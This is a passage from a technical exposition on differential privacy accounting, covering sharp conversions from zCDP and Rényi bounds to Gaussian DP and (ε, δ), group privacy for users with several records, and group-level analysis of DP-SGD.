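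Mechanisms that satisfy the same Rényi bound can also differ in ε at the same δ, as with the earlier yes-or-no mechanism. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (Zhu, Dong and Wang, 2022) compares randomised response at t = 1 with a Gaussian mechanism whose noise has a standard deviation equal to its sensitivity. Both satisfy the Rényi bound α/2. At δ = 0.3, chosen for illustration, the Gaussian mechanism has ε = 0.277, while randomised response has an ε of at least 0.471.

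### The sharp conversion

Chen and colleagues proved that randomised response is the worst case. Every ρ-zCDP mechanism is μ-GDP with

μ = 2Φ⁻¹(σ(t)), where t ≥ 0 solves ρ = t · tanh(t/2).

The equation for t has exactly one solution. Randomised response with that t has exactly this ρ and this μ, so no smaller μ is valid for every mechanism.

For the user in the running example, ρ = 0.32 gives t = 0.822. Then σ(t) = 0.695, Φ⁻¹(0.695) = 0.509 and μ = 1.02. The theorem requires the Rényi bound to hold for the output with the user compared to the output without, and for the reverse. Group privacy provides both bounds.

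| ρ | √(2ρ), exact for Gaussian noise | μ for any mechanism with this ρ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (one record) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.08 (four records in four parts) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| 0.32 (four records in any parts) | 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.77 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 6.80 | 1.70 |

Chen and colleagues also proved that μ/√ρ increases with ρ, from √π near zero towards √8, so

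√(πρ) ≤ μ ≤ √(8ρ).

For ρ = 0.32, these bounds are 1.003 and 1.6. When ρ is small enough to give useful privacy, the lower bound is a good approximation, but only the upper bound is safe to report without solving for t.

The upper bound limits how much a GDP guarantee can weaken when an accountant records it as zCDP and converts it back. A μ-GDP mechanism is (μ²/2)-zCDP, and converting back gives a GDP parameter of at most √(8 · μ²/2) = 2μ. The factor approaches 2 only when μ is so large that the original guarantee provides almost no privacy. In the running example, the two conversions raise the GDP parameter from 0.8 to 1.02. At a 5% false positive rate, a guarantee of μ = 0.8 allows an attacker to detect the user at most 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for μ = 1.02.

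A data holder who starts with a target μ can avoid solving for t, because the inverse has an explicit formula:

ρ = (2Φ(μ/2) − 1) · log[Φ(μ/2) / Φ(−μ/2)].

For μ = 0.8, this gives ρ = 0.200. When users have up to four records, reaching this ρ requires noise with a standard deviation of 6.33. Because the noise is Gaussian, a standard deviation of 5 is enough for μ = 0.8, so accounting through ρ alone requires a standard deviation 27% larger.

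The conversion is most useful when nobody has worked out μ directly. Chen and colleagues give the example of the discrete Gaussian mechanism, which adds whole-number noise and underlies the 2020 US census releases. Its ρ is known, but they know of no direct GDP analysis. The theorem also implies that, for any estimation problem, the lowest possible worst-case error under ρ-zCDP lies between those under √(8ρ)-GDP and √(2ρ)-GDP. A limit on accuracy proved under one definition therefore carries over to the other, with μ changed by at most a factor of 2.

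### Why no mechanism does worse

Chen and colleagues' proof is by contradiction. Suppose a ρ-zCDP mechanism is not μ-GDP for the μ in the theorem. Then for some pair of neighbours there is a test with false positive rate p and detection rate q such that

Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p) > μ.

The left-hand side is the distance between two bell curves that would give the same p and q. We call this distance the separation of the test.

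The test's answer is "yes" with probability q if the user is in the data and p if not. Applying the test to the mechanism's output is post-processing, which cannot increase a Rényi divergence. So if the mechanism is ρ-zCDP, the Rényi divergence between the two distributions of the answer must be at most ρα at every order α, in both directions. Finding one order at which the divergence is larger gives a contradiction.

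For example, suppose someone claims to have a test against a 0.32-zCDP release that detects the user 86.4% of the time with a 50% false positive rate. Its separation is 1.1, more than the 1.02 that the theorem allows. At order 2, the divergence of the coin without the user from the coin with the user is

log(0.5²/0.864 + 0.5²/0.136) ≈ 0.76,

but zCDP allows at most 0.64. The claimed test can't exist.

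Order 2 works here because of a general rule for choosing the order. Write u and v for the log-odds of p and q, so that p = σ(u) and q = σ(v), and let h(s) = log cosh(s/2). The divergence between the two coins then satisfies

(α − 1) · D_α = h(αu + (1 − α)v) − αh(u) − (1 − α)h(v).

The first term is awkward because it mixes α, u and v. If u + v is positive, choosing α = 2v/(v − u) makes its argument equal to −v. Since h(−v) = h(v), the formula simplifies to

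D_α/α = (v − u)/(v + u) · [h(v) − h(u)].

In the example, u is 0, so the chosen order is 2, and D_α/α is 0.379. If u + v is negative, swapping the two kinds of error gives the same result. If u + v is zero, the two error rates are equal and the chosen order falls to 1. The coins are then those of randomised response, and the limit of the formula is v · tanh(v/2).

The remaining step, which is the hardest part of the proof and takes several pages of calculus, is to compare tests that have the same separation but different balances between the two errors. Chen and colleagues hold the separation fixed, move the midpoint of u and v away from zero, and show that the expression above never decreases. Equal error rates therefore give the lowest value. At a separation of 1.1, that value is 0.372, below the 0.379 of the unbalanced test but still above 0.32. For any separation greater than μ, the lowest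 value exceeds ρ, which contradicts the zCDP bound.

### Using the whole Rényi curve

The sharp conversion reduces a guarantee to one number, μ, and the resulting μ-GDP curve can overstate the privacy loss at most false positive rates. Riess and colleagues instead keep the whole trade-off function, and their conversion accepts a Rényi curve ε(α) of any shape.

At a single order α above 1, the bound on the coin flips becomes a condition on the pair (p, q):

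p^α · q^(1−α) + (1 − p)^α · (1 − q)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)ε(α)),

and the same with p and q exchanged. The pairs that satisfy both inequalities form a convex region, which contains every test that an attacker could run against the mechanism. No smaller region would do. For any pair inside it, the mechanism that simply flips a coin with probability q or p satisfies the Rényi bound at that order, and its output is a test with exactly those rates.

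If a mechanism satisfies the bounds at every order, the attacker's error rates must lie in the intersection of all the regions. The lowest possible false negative rate at a given false positive rate is therefore the largest of the minimums from the separate orders. Zhu and colleagues had already proposed this rule. They noticed that for the Gaussian mechanism's Rényi curve, the resulting trade-off function touches that of randomised response, so no rule could improve on it at every false positive rate. They conjectured that no rule could improve on it at any false positive rate, for any Rényi curve.

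Riess and colleagues proved the conjecture. Each point on the edge of the intersection gives the error rates for a coin-flip mechanism. Because the point lies in every region, this mechanism satisfies the whole Rényi curve. Any conversion that gave a stronger privacy guarantee at that point would therefore be wrong for this mechanism.

For the line 0.32α at orders above 1, the highest detection rates are:

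| False positive rate | Actual Gaussian noise, μ = 0.8 | Best conversion of the line | Sharp GDP conversion, μ = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 19.9% | 25.0% | 26.5% |
| 30.5% | 61.4% | 69.5% | 69.5% |

The two conversions agree only where the false positive and false negative rates are both 30.5%. That point determines μ, so the GDP curve is lower than necessary elsewhere. The Rényi order that gives the tightest bound depends on the false positive rate. It is about 4.6 at a rate of 0.1% and about 2.7 at 5%, while at 30.5% the tightest bound is the limit as the order falls to 1.

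Orders between 0.5 and 1 can tighten the result further. The definition of Rényi divergence still works there, but the factor 1/(α − 1) is negative, so the inequality for the region reverses. At order 0.5, the divergence is

D_0.5(P‖Q) = −2 log Σ √(P(y) · Q(y)),

which measures how little the two distributions overlap. Gaussian noise with μ = 0.8 has a divergence of 0.16 at this order. Randomised response with t = 0.822, the worst case for 0.32-zCDP, has 0.164. It satisfies the line 0.32α at every order above 1 but exceeds it at 0.5, so a bound at order 0.5 rules it out. Adding that bound raises the lowest equal error rates from 30.5% to 30.8%. Orders below 0.5 add nothing, because swapping P and Q turns a divergence of order α into a multiple of one of order 1 − α.

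The definition of zCDP and the k² rule for group privacy cover only orders above 1. To use lower orders for a user with four records, a data holder must derive the user's bound at those orders separately rather than extend the line 0.32α to them.

Even when it uses every order from 0.5 up, the conversion remains well below the true trade-off function for Gaussian noise, where the equal error rates are 34.5%. The loss comes from replacing a noisy count with a yes-or-no answer. At the threshold that gives equal error rates, the yes-or-no answers have a ρ of only 0.200, while the noisy counts have 0.32. The conversion must also hold for mechanisms with only two outputs, which lose no information when a test reduces them to yes or no.

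Balle and colleagues explain this with the 2-cut of a divergence, which is the largest value it can take after the outputs are reduced to two outcomes. The divergence behind (ε, δ)-differential privacy equals its 2-cut, so tests capture it completely. For Rényi divergence, no finite number of outcomes is always enough to recover the original value. A Rényi bound therefore limits every test, but those limits together do not imply the Rényi bound.

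For randomised response, by contrast, Riess and colleagues prove that their conversion recovers the trade-off function exactly from the Rényi curve. As the Rényi order grows, the region approaches the one for pure differential privacy, which is exactly the set of tests available against randomised response.

Software computes the conversion on a grid of orders. Riess and colleagues use orders from 0.5 to 100, and computing a thousand points of the trade-off function takes a few hundred milliseconds. Leaving out orders is safe because it can only enlarge the intersection. But a grid that has a largest order can't be used to prove μ-GDP for any μ.

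### Why a largest order rules out a finite μ

Chen and colleagues note that a bound at one finite order does not generally imply any finite μ. The reason lies in very small false positive rates. Suppose the only bound is ε(α) at one order α, and consider a coin-flip mechanism with

q = C · p^((α−1)/α), where C = (e^((α−1)ε(α)) − 1)^(1/α).

In the expectation that defines D_α, the "yes" outcome contributes q^α · p^(1−α) = C^α, and the "no" outcome contributes at most 1. The total is at most e^((α−1)ε(α)), so the mechanism satisfies the bound in this direction. The divergence in the other direction goes to zero as p does, so the mechanism satisfies both bounds when p is small enough.

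The test's detection rate is C · p^(−1/α) times its false positive rate. For two Gaussians at distance μ, this ratio grows only roughly like e^(μ√(2 log(1/p))) as p shrinks. Since p^(−1/α) equals e^(log(1/p)/α), and log(1/p) eventually outgrows any multiple of its square root, for any μ the coin-flip mechanism's ratio exceeds the Gaussian ratio once p is small enough.

For instance, suppose an accountant gives the user's bound only at order 2, where it is 0.64. Then C is 0.947, and the detection rate can be almost the square root of the false positive rate:

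| False positive rate | Detection rate that the bound allows | μ needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.37 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.88 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.60 |
| 10⁻³² | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3.63 |

Adding bounds at lower orders does not help. If α is the largest available order, the divergence of these coin flips at any fixed lower order goes to zero as p goes to zero. The same argument therefore applies to any finite grid of orders and to truncated CDP, where the bound ρα holds only up to an order ω.

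Group privacy makes the problem worse by lowering the largest order. If an accountant provides a linear Rényi bound for one record up to order 32, the bound for a user with four records stops at order 8. Strictly, the bound then guarantees no finite μ for the user, but it still limits attackers to the trade-off curve for μ = 1.02 unless their false positive or false negative rate is below about 10⁻³⁴. With only order 2, the bound fails to guarantee that curve even at a false positive rate of 10⁻⁴.

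A bound at order infinity would solve the problem. Chen and colleagues recall that every ε-differentially private mechanism is μ-GDP with μ = 2Φ⁻¹(σ(ε)). With Laplace noise of scale 4, a user with four records has a pure bound of ε = 1, so μ = 1.23. Gaussian noise has no finite bound at order infinity, so the data holder needs to prove the bound ρα for every finite order α. The formula for a count with Gaussian noise gives this bound, but a list of numbers from an accountant covers only some of the orders.

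### What to report without a finite μ

The simplest alternative is an (ε, δ) pair. In the running example, the best order for δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 6.5, so a line that stops at order 8 still gives ε = 3.67. Dong and colleagues show how a reader can combine several such pairs. Each pair implies that at false positive rate p, the false negative rate is at least the largest of

0, 1 − δ − e^ε · p, and e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − p).

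The highest of these values over all the reported pairs gives a valid trade-off function. If every δ is positive, this function gives no finite μ, because each pair allows an attacker to detect the user with probability δ without raising a false alarm.

A data holder with a Rényi curve can instead publish the trade-off function from Riess and colleagues' conversion, together with the orders used. If readers want a single μ, the data holder should state which error rates it covers, for example "μ = 1.02 whenever both error rates are above 10⁻³⁰". The release should not be called 1.02-GDP, because the bounds do not prove that guarantee at all error rates.

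Some mechanisms have no finite μ, so a better accountant would not help. One example is the earlier release with noise proportional to the count, where a user's four purchases more than double the variance. If an attacker looks for outputs far from the centre, the detection rate shrinks roughly like the square root of the false positive rate. For any finite μ, this exceeds the detection rate that μ-GDP allows once the false positive rate is small enough.

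Zhu and colleagues describe an algorithm that publishes an exact answer if a noisy check indicates that changing a few records would not affect it. The check can wrongly pass with probability δ, and the exact answer may then reveal a record with certainty. The algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but its Rényi divergence is infinite at every order, so neither RDP nor GDP can describe it.

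For Gaussian noise of fixed size, however, a missing μ reflects only the limits of the accounting. The data holder can calculate μ directly from how far one user can shift the counts. An auditor who has only the record-level ρ can get slightly below 1.02 by converting ρ before applying group privacy.

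## The order in which the steps are applied

A data holder who starts from record-level Rényi bounds can take the maximum over parts, apply group privacy and convert the guarantee in more than one order. Every order in this section gives a valid guarantee, but the privacy parameters differ. For a user with four records in the running example, μ is 1.02 if the conversion to GDP comes last and 1.00 if it comes before group privacy. Converting last gives the tighter (ε, δ) guarantee, however, with ε = 3.67 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.77 when the conversion comes before group privacy.

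### The maximum and conversion

Suppose the shop assigns customers to the ten parts by account number. All of a user's records then lie in one part, so the maximum rule applies to user-level bounds. The shop can either take the pointwise maximum of the ten user-level curves and convert it, or convert each curve separately and report the largest result.

The second method is valid because removing a user changes the output distribution of only one part, so an attacker learns nothing about that user from the other nine outputs. It is also never worse. Write C[·] for the ε that a conversion gives for a Rényi curve at a fixed δ. Then

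ε_i(α) ≤ max_j ε_j(α) at every order α, so C[ε_i] ≤ C[max_j ε_j] for every part i,

and therefore max_i C[ε_i] ≤ C[max_j ε_j].

The proof only needs a conversion that never gives a smaller ε for a higher curve, which is true of all the formulas above.

The two methods differ when the curves cross. Suppose nine parts use Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5, and the tenth uses Laplace noise of scale 4/3. A user with four records in a Gaussian part has the curve 0.32α, which converts to ε = 3.67 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A user with four records in the Laplace part has a pure bound of ε = 3. Converting each curve separately and taking the larger ε therefore gives 3.67 for everyone. The maximum curve follows the Laplace part up to order 9.1 and the Gaussian parts above that, and the lowest ε it gives is 3.95. This is higher because at order 6.5, the best order for the Gaussian parts, the Laplace curve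 is 2.89 and the Gaussian curve is only 2.08, so the maximum curve overstates the privacy loss of users in the Gaussian parts.

The order of the steps makes no difference if one curve is the highest at every Rényi order, as in the running example. It also makes no difference if each part has only a single number ρ, because μ increases with ρ, so the largest ρ gives the largest μ.

The argument also works for trade-off functions. Converting the maximum curve gives a convex function that lies on or below every part's trade-off function. It therefore lies on or below the lower convex envelope of those functions, which Smith and colleagues' rule for disjoint parts would give.

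### Group privacy and GDP

Trade-off functions have their own group privacy rule. Let f be the record-level trade-off function, and let F(a) = 1 − f(a), the highest detection rate an attacker can reach at false positive rate a. Consider any test, and let x_i be the probability that it answers "yes" on the dataset with i of the user's records. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so x₁ ≤ F(x₀), x₂ ≤ F(x₁), and so on. Since F is increasing, x_k is at most F applied k times to x₀. Dong and colleagues write the resulting guarantee for k records as

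1 − (1 − f)^∘k,

where ∘k means applying the function k times. They show that, in general, no better bound follows from f alone.

For μ-GDP, F(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + μ). Each application of F adds μ to the argument of Φ, so k applications add kμ, and the mechanism is kμ-GDP for groups of k. In the running example, μ is 0.2 for one record. At a 5% false positive rate, an attacker's detection rate is at most 7.4% for one record, 10.7% for two, 14.8% for three and 19.9% for four, where μ = 0.8.

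For a pure guarantee, the rule can give a tighter bound than multiplying ε by k. For example, when ε = 0.25 for one record, multiplying first gives ε = 1 for four records, which allows a detection rate of up to 73.1% at a false positive rate of 26.9%. Converting ε = 0.25 to a trade-off function and then applying F four times allows at most 66.2%. The true maximum for Laplace noise of scale 4, when all four records shift the same count, is 65.8%. Dong and colleagues prove that the gap between the rule's bound and the true Laplace figure vanishes as k grows with kε fixed. The limit is the trade-off function of two Laplace distributions, which no single pair (ε, δ) can describe.

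Now suppose that an auditor knows only ρ for one record. Write μ(ρ) for the sharp conversion from zCDP to GDP. The auditor can apply the k² rule and then convert, which gives μ(k²ρ), or convert and then multiply, which gives kμ(ρ). Chen and colleagues prove that

kμ(ρ) ≤ μ(k²ρ),

with strict inequality when ρ > 0 and k > 1. They prove a similar result for several releases that use the same data:

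√(μ(ρ₁)² + … + μ(ρ_n)²) ≤ μ(ρ₁ + … + ρ_n).

Both results follow because μ(ρ)² is convex in ρ and zero at ρ = 0. Between any two of its points, a convex function lies on or below the straight line joining them. The line from zero to k²ρ gives μ(ρ)² ≤ μ(k²ρ)²/k², and taking square roots gives the group privacy result. For several releases, the line from zero to the total gives μ(ρ_i)² ≤ (ρ_i/Σρ_j) · μ(Σρ_j)², and summing over i gives the second result.

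The convexity is harder to prove because μ(ρ) involves Φ⁻¹. Chen and colleagues study the inverse instead, treating ρ as a function of s = μ². If t is the log-odds of the matching randomised response, they find that

dρ/ds = (1 + t/sinh t) · J′(s), where J(s) = −log[4Φ(√s/2)Φ(−√s/2)].

The first factor falls as s grows, because t grows with s and t/sinh t falls as t grows. For the second, they show that the product in square brackets is the average of e^(−sA) for a positive random variable A. J′(s) is then an average of A weighted by e^(−sA). A larger s shifts the weight towards small values of A, so the second factor falls too. The slope of ρ against μ² therefore keeps falling, which makes μ² convex in ρ.

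The ratio μ²/ρ therefore rises with ρ, so it is best to convert while ρ is small. In the running example, converting first gives 4 × μ(0.02) = 4 × 0.251 = 1.004, and converting last gives μ(0.32) = 1.018. The gain is only 1.4% because the ratio changes little between these two values of ρ. The gain is larger with less noise. If σ were 1, converting first would give 5.1 and converting last 6.8, though neither offers much privacy. Repeated releases are a more realistic case. For a hundred releases on the same records, each with ρ = 0.02, an auditor gets μ = 2.51 by converting each one first and 2.77 by adding the ρ's first. The exact figure for Gaussian noise is 2.

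Converting first gives a smaller μ because it keeps more information. A user-level guarantee of 0.32-zCDP includes randomised response with ρ = 0.32, so μ must be 1.02 to cover it. A chain of four steps, each with ρ = 0.02, can't produce that mechanism because its μ is at most 1.004. But an auditor who receives only the user-level ρ can't rule the mechanism out.

An auditor who wants the strongest guarantee can use the method of Riess and colleagues to convert the record-level curve to a full trade-off function, then apply the f-DP group rule to that function. The function lies on or above the GDP curve for μ = 0.251, so after four applications the guarantee is at least as strong as GDP with μ = 1.004 at every false positive rate.

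### The exception for bounded-range mechanisms

For a ν-bounded-range mechanism, such as the exponential mechanism, group privacy should come before the conversion. Chen and colleagues prove that such a mechanism is μ-GDP with

μ = 2Φ⁻¹(σ(ν/2)),

where σ(·) is the logistic function, and that no smaller μ covers the whole class. Ganev and colleagues give a separate proof of the same formula. Converting through zCDP can't improve on it and is usually looser.

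The theorem also covers the wider class of mechanisms that satisfy ν-logistic differential privacy. A mechanism belongs to this class if the log-odds of an attacker's detection rate exceed the log-odds of the false positive rate by at most ν. Every ν-bounded-range mechanism meets this condition, as does a count with noise from the logistic distribution. For k records, the log-odds can rise by ν with each record changed, so the group bound is kν.

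The inequality for group privacy reverses here because this μ is a concave function of ν, so the μ for kν is at most k times the μ for ν. With ν = 0.4 and four records, applying group privacy first gives a range of 1.6 and μ = 0.99, while converting first gives μ = 4 × 0.2505 = 1.00. With ν = 2 and four records, applying group privacy first gives μ = 4.19, while converting first gives μ = 4.93.

The algebra behind the exception is short. Randomised response with log-odds t is the worst case in both conversions, and there

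μ = 2Φ⁻¹(σ(t)), ν = 2t, ρ = t · tanh(t/2).

When t is small, μ, ν and √ρ are all proportional to t. When t is large, ν still grows like t, but μ and √ρ grow like √t. As t rises, μ/ν therefore falls, while μ/√ρ rises. Group privacy multiplies both ν and √ρ by k. Multiplying before the conversion to μ, rather than after it, therefore gives a smaller μ when converting from ν and a larger μ when converting from √ρ.

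The f-DP group rule supplies at least part of the intuitive explanation that Chen and colleagues say is unclear. If a trade-off function f lies on or above G_μ, applying the rule to both preserves their order, so the result for k records lies on or above G_kμ. Applying group privacy directly to the trade-off function is therefore never worse than converting it to GDP first. For logistic mechanisms, the kν bound is exactly this rule, since adding ν to the log-odds k times adds kν. The argument does not apply to the k² rule for zCDP, because that rule works on the Rényi bound.

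For several releases, however, Chen and colleagues show that converting before adding is better for bounded-range mechanisms too. Suppose a user has two records in each of two parts, and each part runs an exponential mechanism with ν = 0.4. Group privacy within each part gives a range of 0.8, which converts to μ = 0.50, and combining the two parts gives μ = √(0.50² + 0.50²) = 0.71. Adding the ranges before converting would give a range of 1.6 and μ = 0.99.

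An (ε, δ) guarantee for a single bounded-range mechanism doesn't require zCDP or GDP. If the range for four records is 1.6, the privacy loss never exceeds 1.6. Ganev and colleagues' exact curve for bounded-range mechanisms lowers this to ε = 1.59 at δ = 10⁻⁵, whereas converting the range to zCDP first, with ρ = 0.32, would give ε = 3.67.

### Group privacy and (ε, δ)

An (ε, δ) guarantee for one record also extends to k records. Apply the definition once for each step of the chain, writing P_i(S) for the probability of an output in S when i of the user's records are present:

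P₂(S) ≤ e^ε · P₁(S) + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₀(S) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

Each further step multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After k steps, the coefficient of δ is 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε), and summing this geometric series gives the rule in the form stated by Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*:

P_k(S) ≤ e^(kε) · P₀(S) + (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) · δ.

The chain in the other direction gives the same bound with P₀ and P_k exchanged.

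In the running example, the exact Gaussian curve gives ε = 0.726 for one record at δ = 10⁻⁵. For four records, ε becomes 2.90 and δ grows by a factor of 16, to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Kato and colleagues replace every term of the series with the largest one, which gives a simpler factor, k · e^((k−1)ε), that would multiply δ by 35.

Replacing a user's four records with four others takes eight steps. Starting from the same ε and δ, these steps would give ε = 5.80 and a δ about 310 times the original.

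The group rule can also handle a group of random size. *The Cost of Privacy* (2019) considers an analyst who draws rows at random with replacement and runs a private mechanism on the sample, so one person's row may appear several times. The proof applies the group rule for r copies and adds the probability of more than r copies to δ. If the dataset is large and the analyst draws as many rows as it contains, a given row appears more than four times with probability 0.4%, which is far too much to add to δ. With r = 8, the probability is about 10⁻⁶, but the analyst must multiply ε by 8.

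To reach δ = 10⁻⁵ for the user, the data holder must start from a smaller δ for the record. A smaller δ raises the record's ε, which raises the growth factor, so the data holder must solve for the record's ε and δ together. The exact Gaussian curve gives ε = 0.87 and δ = 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ for one record. The growth factor is then 23, and the user's guarantee is ε = 3.48 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An auditor who knows only ρ = 0.02 and uses the sharper formula gets ε = 3.77.

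Kato and colleagues compared the two orders in their simulated training run, searching for the record-level δ numerically. For some small groups, converting first gave a lower ε, by a factor of up to about three. For large groups, their search became numerically unstable. They used Mironov's power-of-two rule for the Rényi bound, and in the running example the choice of rule determines which order gives the lower ε. Converting first gives 3.77, while applying the Rényi bound first and then the sharper formula gives 5.84 with the power-of-two rule and 3.67 with the k² rule.

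### All the routes for four records in one part

The table gives the result of each route for a user whose four records are all in one part. The first column shows what the person doing the accounting knows about a single record.

| Known for one record | Steps, in order | User's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.02 | k² rule, convert to GDP | μ = 1.02 |
| ρ = 0.02 | convert to GDP, multiply by 4 | μ = 1.00 |
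| Gaussian noise, μ = 0.2 | multiply by 4 | μ = 0.80 (exact) |
| ρ = 0.02 | power-of-two rule, convert to (ε, δ) | ε = 5.84 |
| ρ = 0.02 | k² rule, convert to GDP, convert to (ε, δ) | ε = 4.47 |
| ρ = 0.02 | convert to GDP, multiply by 4, convert to (ε, δ) | ε = 4.40 |
| ρ = 0.02 | convert to (ε, δ), (ε, δ) group rule | ε = 3.77 |
| ρ = 0.02 | k² rule, convert to (ε, δ) | ε = 3.67 |
| Gaussian noise, μ = 0.2 | convert to (ε, δ), (ε, δ) group rule | ε = 3.48 |
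| Gaussian noise, μ = 0.2 | multiply by 4, convert to (ε, δ) | ε = 3.39 (exact) |

Every ε is at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the conversions from ρ to (ε, δ) use the sharper formula.

The order of steps that gives the best μ does not give the best ε. Converting ρ = 0.02 to GDP and multiplying by 4 gives μ = 1.00. Converting that μ to (ε, δ) at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives ε = 4.40, which is 0.73 more than the 3.67 obtained directly from the Rényi bound. The difference arises because μ is determined by the test with equal error rates and is too loose at the very small false positive rates that matter for this δ. At those rates, μ = 1.00 allows as much privacy loss as Gaussian noise with ρ = 0.50, although the Rényi bound limits ρ to 0.32. Anyone who needs both figures from ρ alone should compute each from the Rényi bound and report μ = 1.00 and ε = 3.67.

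## Analysing the user's effect on the mechanism directly

The lowest figures for a user with four records in one part, μ = 0.8 and ε = 3.39, come from an analysis that uses the way the shop adds its noise. This mechanism-specific analysis compares the output distributions with and without the user. A black-box analysis uses only a guarantee for one record, so its result has to hold for every mechanism with that guarantee.

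For counts with Gaussian noise, direct analysis and group privacy agree if the record-level guarantee is μ = 0.2, because multiplying the sensitivity by four multiplies μ by four. Now suppose the shop publishes the number of distinct customers with the same noise. Removing a customer's only purchase lowers this number by 1, so μ is 0.2 for one record, and group privacy gives 0.8 for four. But removing a customer who made four purchases also lowers the number by only 1, so the true user-level μ is 0.2. Group privacy adds 0.2 for each purchase because removing one record can change the number by 1 in some dataset, but when a customer's four purchases are removed one at a time, only the last removal changes it.

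Ganev and colleagues describe a subtler version of this problem. A record-level trade-off function can be exact at every false positive rate even though no single attack matches the whole curve, because different rates may require different instances of the mechanism and pairs of neighbours. The group rule 1 − (1 − f)^∘k applies the curve at k different false positive rates, so it may combine instances that can't occur in the same release. Comparing the outputs with and without all k records avoids this.

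A direct analysis can also show that a user's risk grows faster than the number of records. Suppose the shop publishes sales only for products whose noisy count exceeds 25, again with noise of standard deviation 5. If one customer is the only buyer of a product, its appearance on the list reveals that customer. The probability of this is 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ if the customer makes one purchase, 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ if the customer buys four such products once each, and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ if the customer buys one of them four times. Ganev and colleagues take the maximum over all the ways to split a user's records. For up to 45 records there are fewer than 100,000 ways, so a computer can check them all.

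### Noisy training on random batches

The choice of analysis matters a lot for DP-SGD, the standard method for training models privately. In each round, DP-SGD puts every record into a batch independently with probability s. For each record in the batch, it computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters affects the error on that record most. It clips any gradient longer than C by shortening it to length C. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and uses the result to update the model. One record therefore shifts the sum by at most C, and the noise multiplier σ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to that maximum shift.

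A user with k records contributes B of them to each batch, where B has a binomial distribution. With four records and a 1% sampling rate, the batch contains none of them 96.06% of the time, one 3.88% of the time and two 0.06% of the time. The probability that it contains all four is one in a hundred million. The noisy sum is therefore a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible subset of the user's records.

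*Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) introduced such mixtures as a tool for privacy accounting and sketched their use for groups of records. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) gave the full proof, which first fixes the model from the previous round and the other people's records in the batch. The user's presence doesn't affect which other records enter, so the outputs with and without the user are mixtures over the same sets, with the same weights. For a given ε, the δ for the two mixtures is at most the largest δ for any one set, so the analysis can treat the other records as known.

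Next, Ganesh subtracts the gradients of the other records and divides by C. Without the user, only noise remains, centred at zero. With the user, the centre is the sum of B gradients of length at most 1, so it is at most B away from zero. A lemma from the 2023 paper shows that the worst case is a shift of exactly B in a fixed direction. This reduces a comparison in millions of dimensions to one between two distributions on a line:

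N(0, σ²) and N(B, σ²), where B ~ Binomial(k, s).

This pair bounds the privacy loss in each round, whatever the earlier outputs were. To account for T rounds, software computes the distribution of the privacy loss for one round and takes its T-fold convolution, which is the distribution of a sum of T independent losses. This distribution determines δ for any chosen ε. The mixture is not symmetric, so the software computes δ both for adding the user and for removing the user, and takes the larger value.

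The bound is exact if the attacker sees the model after every round. For example, if the user's gradients are always −1 and everyone else's are 0, each update reveals a draw from one of the two distributions above. Ganesh conjectures that publishing only the final model would improve the guarantee little, if at all, for general training problems. It can help in special cases, such as when the loss is linear in the parameters. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* gives an example of this kind in which hiding the intermediate models lowers ε for one record from 0.806 to 0.291.

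Many training programs use batches of a fixed size instead. Each of the user's records in the batch then takes the place of someone else's, which can shift the sum by 2C instead of C. To account for this, Ganesh doubles the shifts and replaces the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric, which describes draws without replacement. If the dataset is much larger than the batch, doubling the noise gives nearly the same ε as before.

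*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to other kinds of noise and sampling, and to Rényi bounds. It also lets each member of a group decide separately whether to contribute, whereas Ganesh's group joins or leaves together. The method pairs the possible batches from one dataset with those from the other and bounds the divergence for each pairing. Comparing single batches can give worse bounds than a black-box analysis, so the method sorts the batches by an event, such as how many of the group's records they contain, and compares whole mixtures.

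### The gain over black-box conversion

Ganesh tested the method in a common benchmark setting, with 2,000 rounds, a 1% sampling rate and δ = 10⁻⁶. The user's ε grew almost linearly with the number of records, even when ε was around 50. The black-box comparison computed an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record and then applied the (ε, δ) group rule, and its ε grew exponentially. At σ = 1, the software returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, because the black-box approach required a guarantee for one record at an extremely small δ.

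Part of that gap comes from the particular black-box rule. The next table compares several ways to bound the privacy loss for a user with four records in the same setting, at σ = 1. Every row uses Rényi bounds at whole-number orders and the sharper conversion formula.

| Route | User's ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| Rényi divergence of the binomial mixture | 17.2 |
| Record-level curve at orders 5 to 8, group privacy sum, conversion | 18.9 |
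| Conversion, (ε, δ) group rule with the geometric series | 23.3 |
| Power-of-two rule, conversion | 28.5 |
| Conversion, (ε, δ) group rule with the factor k · e^(kε), as in Ganesh's comparison | 32.9 |

For one record, the same method gives ε = 3.25. Ganesh's convolution doesn't convert from a Rényi bound, so its ε for the user is at most 17.2. The best black-box route comes within 10% of the mixture's figure, but only because order 2 happens to work well for this user. At order 3, the group privacy sum uses the record-level curve at orders 9 to 12, where the curve rises steeply, and the bound is about 270 times too large.

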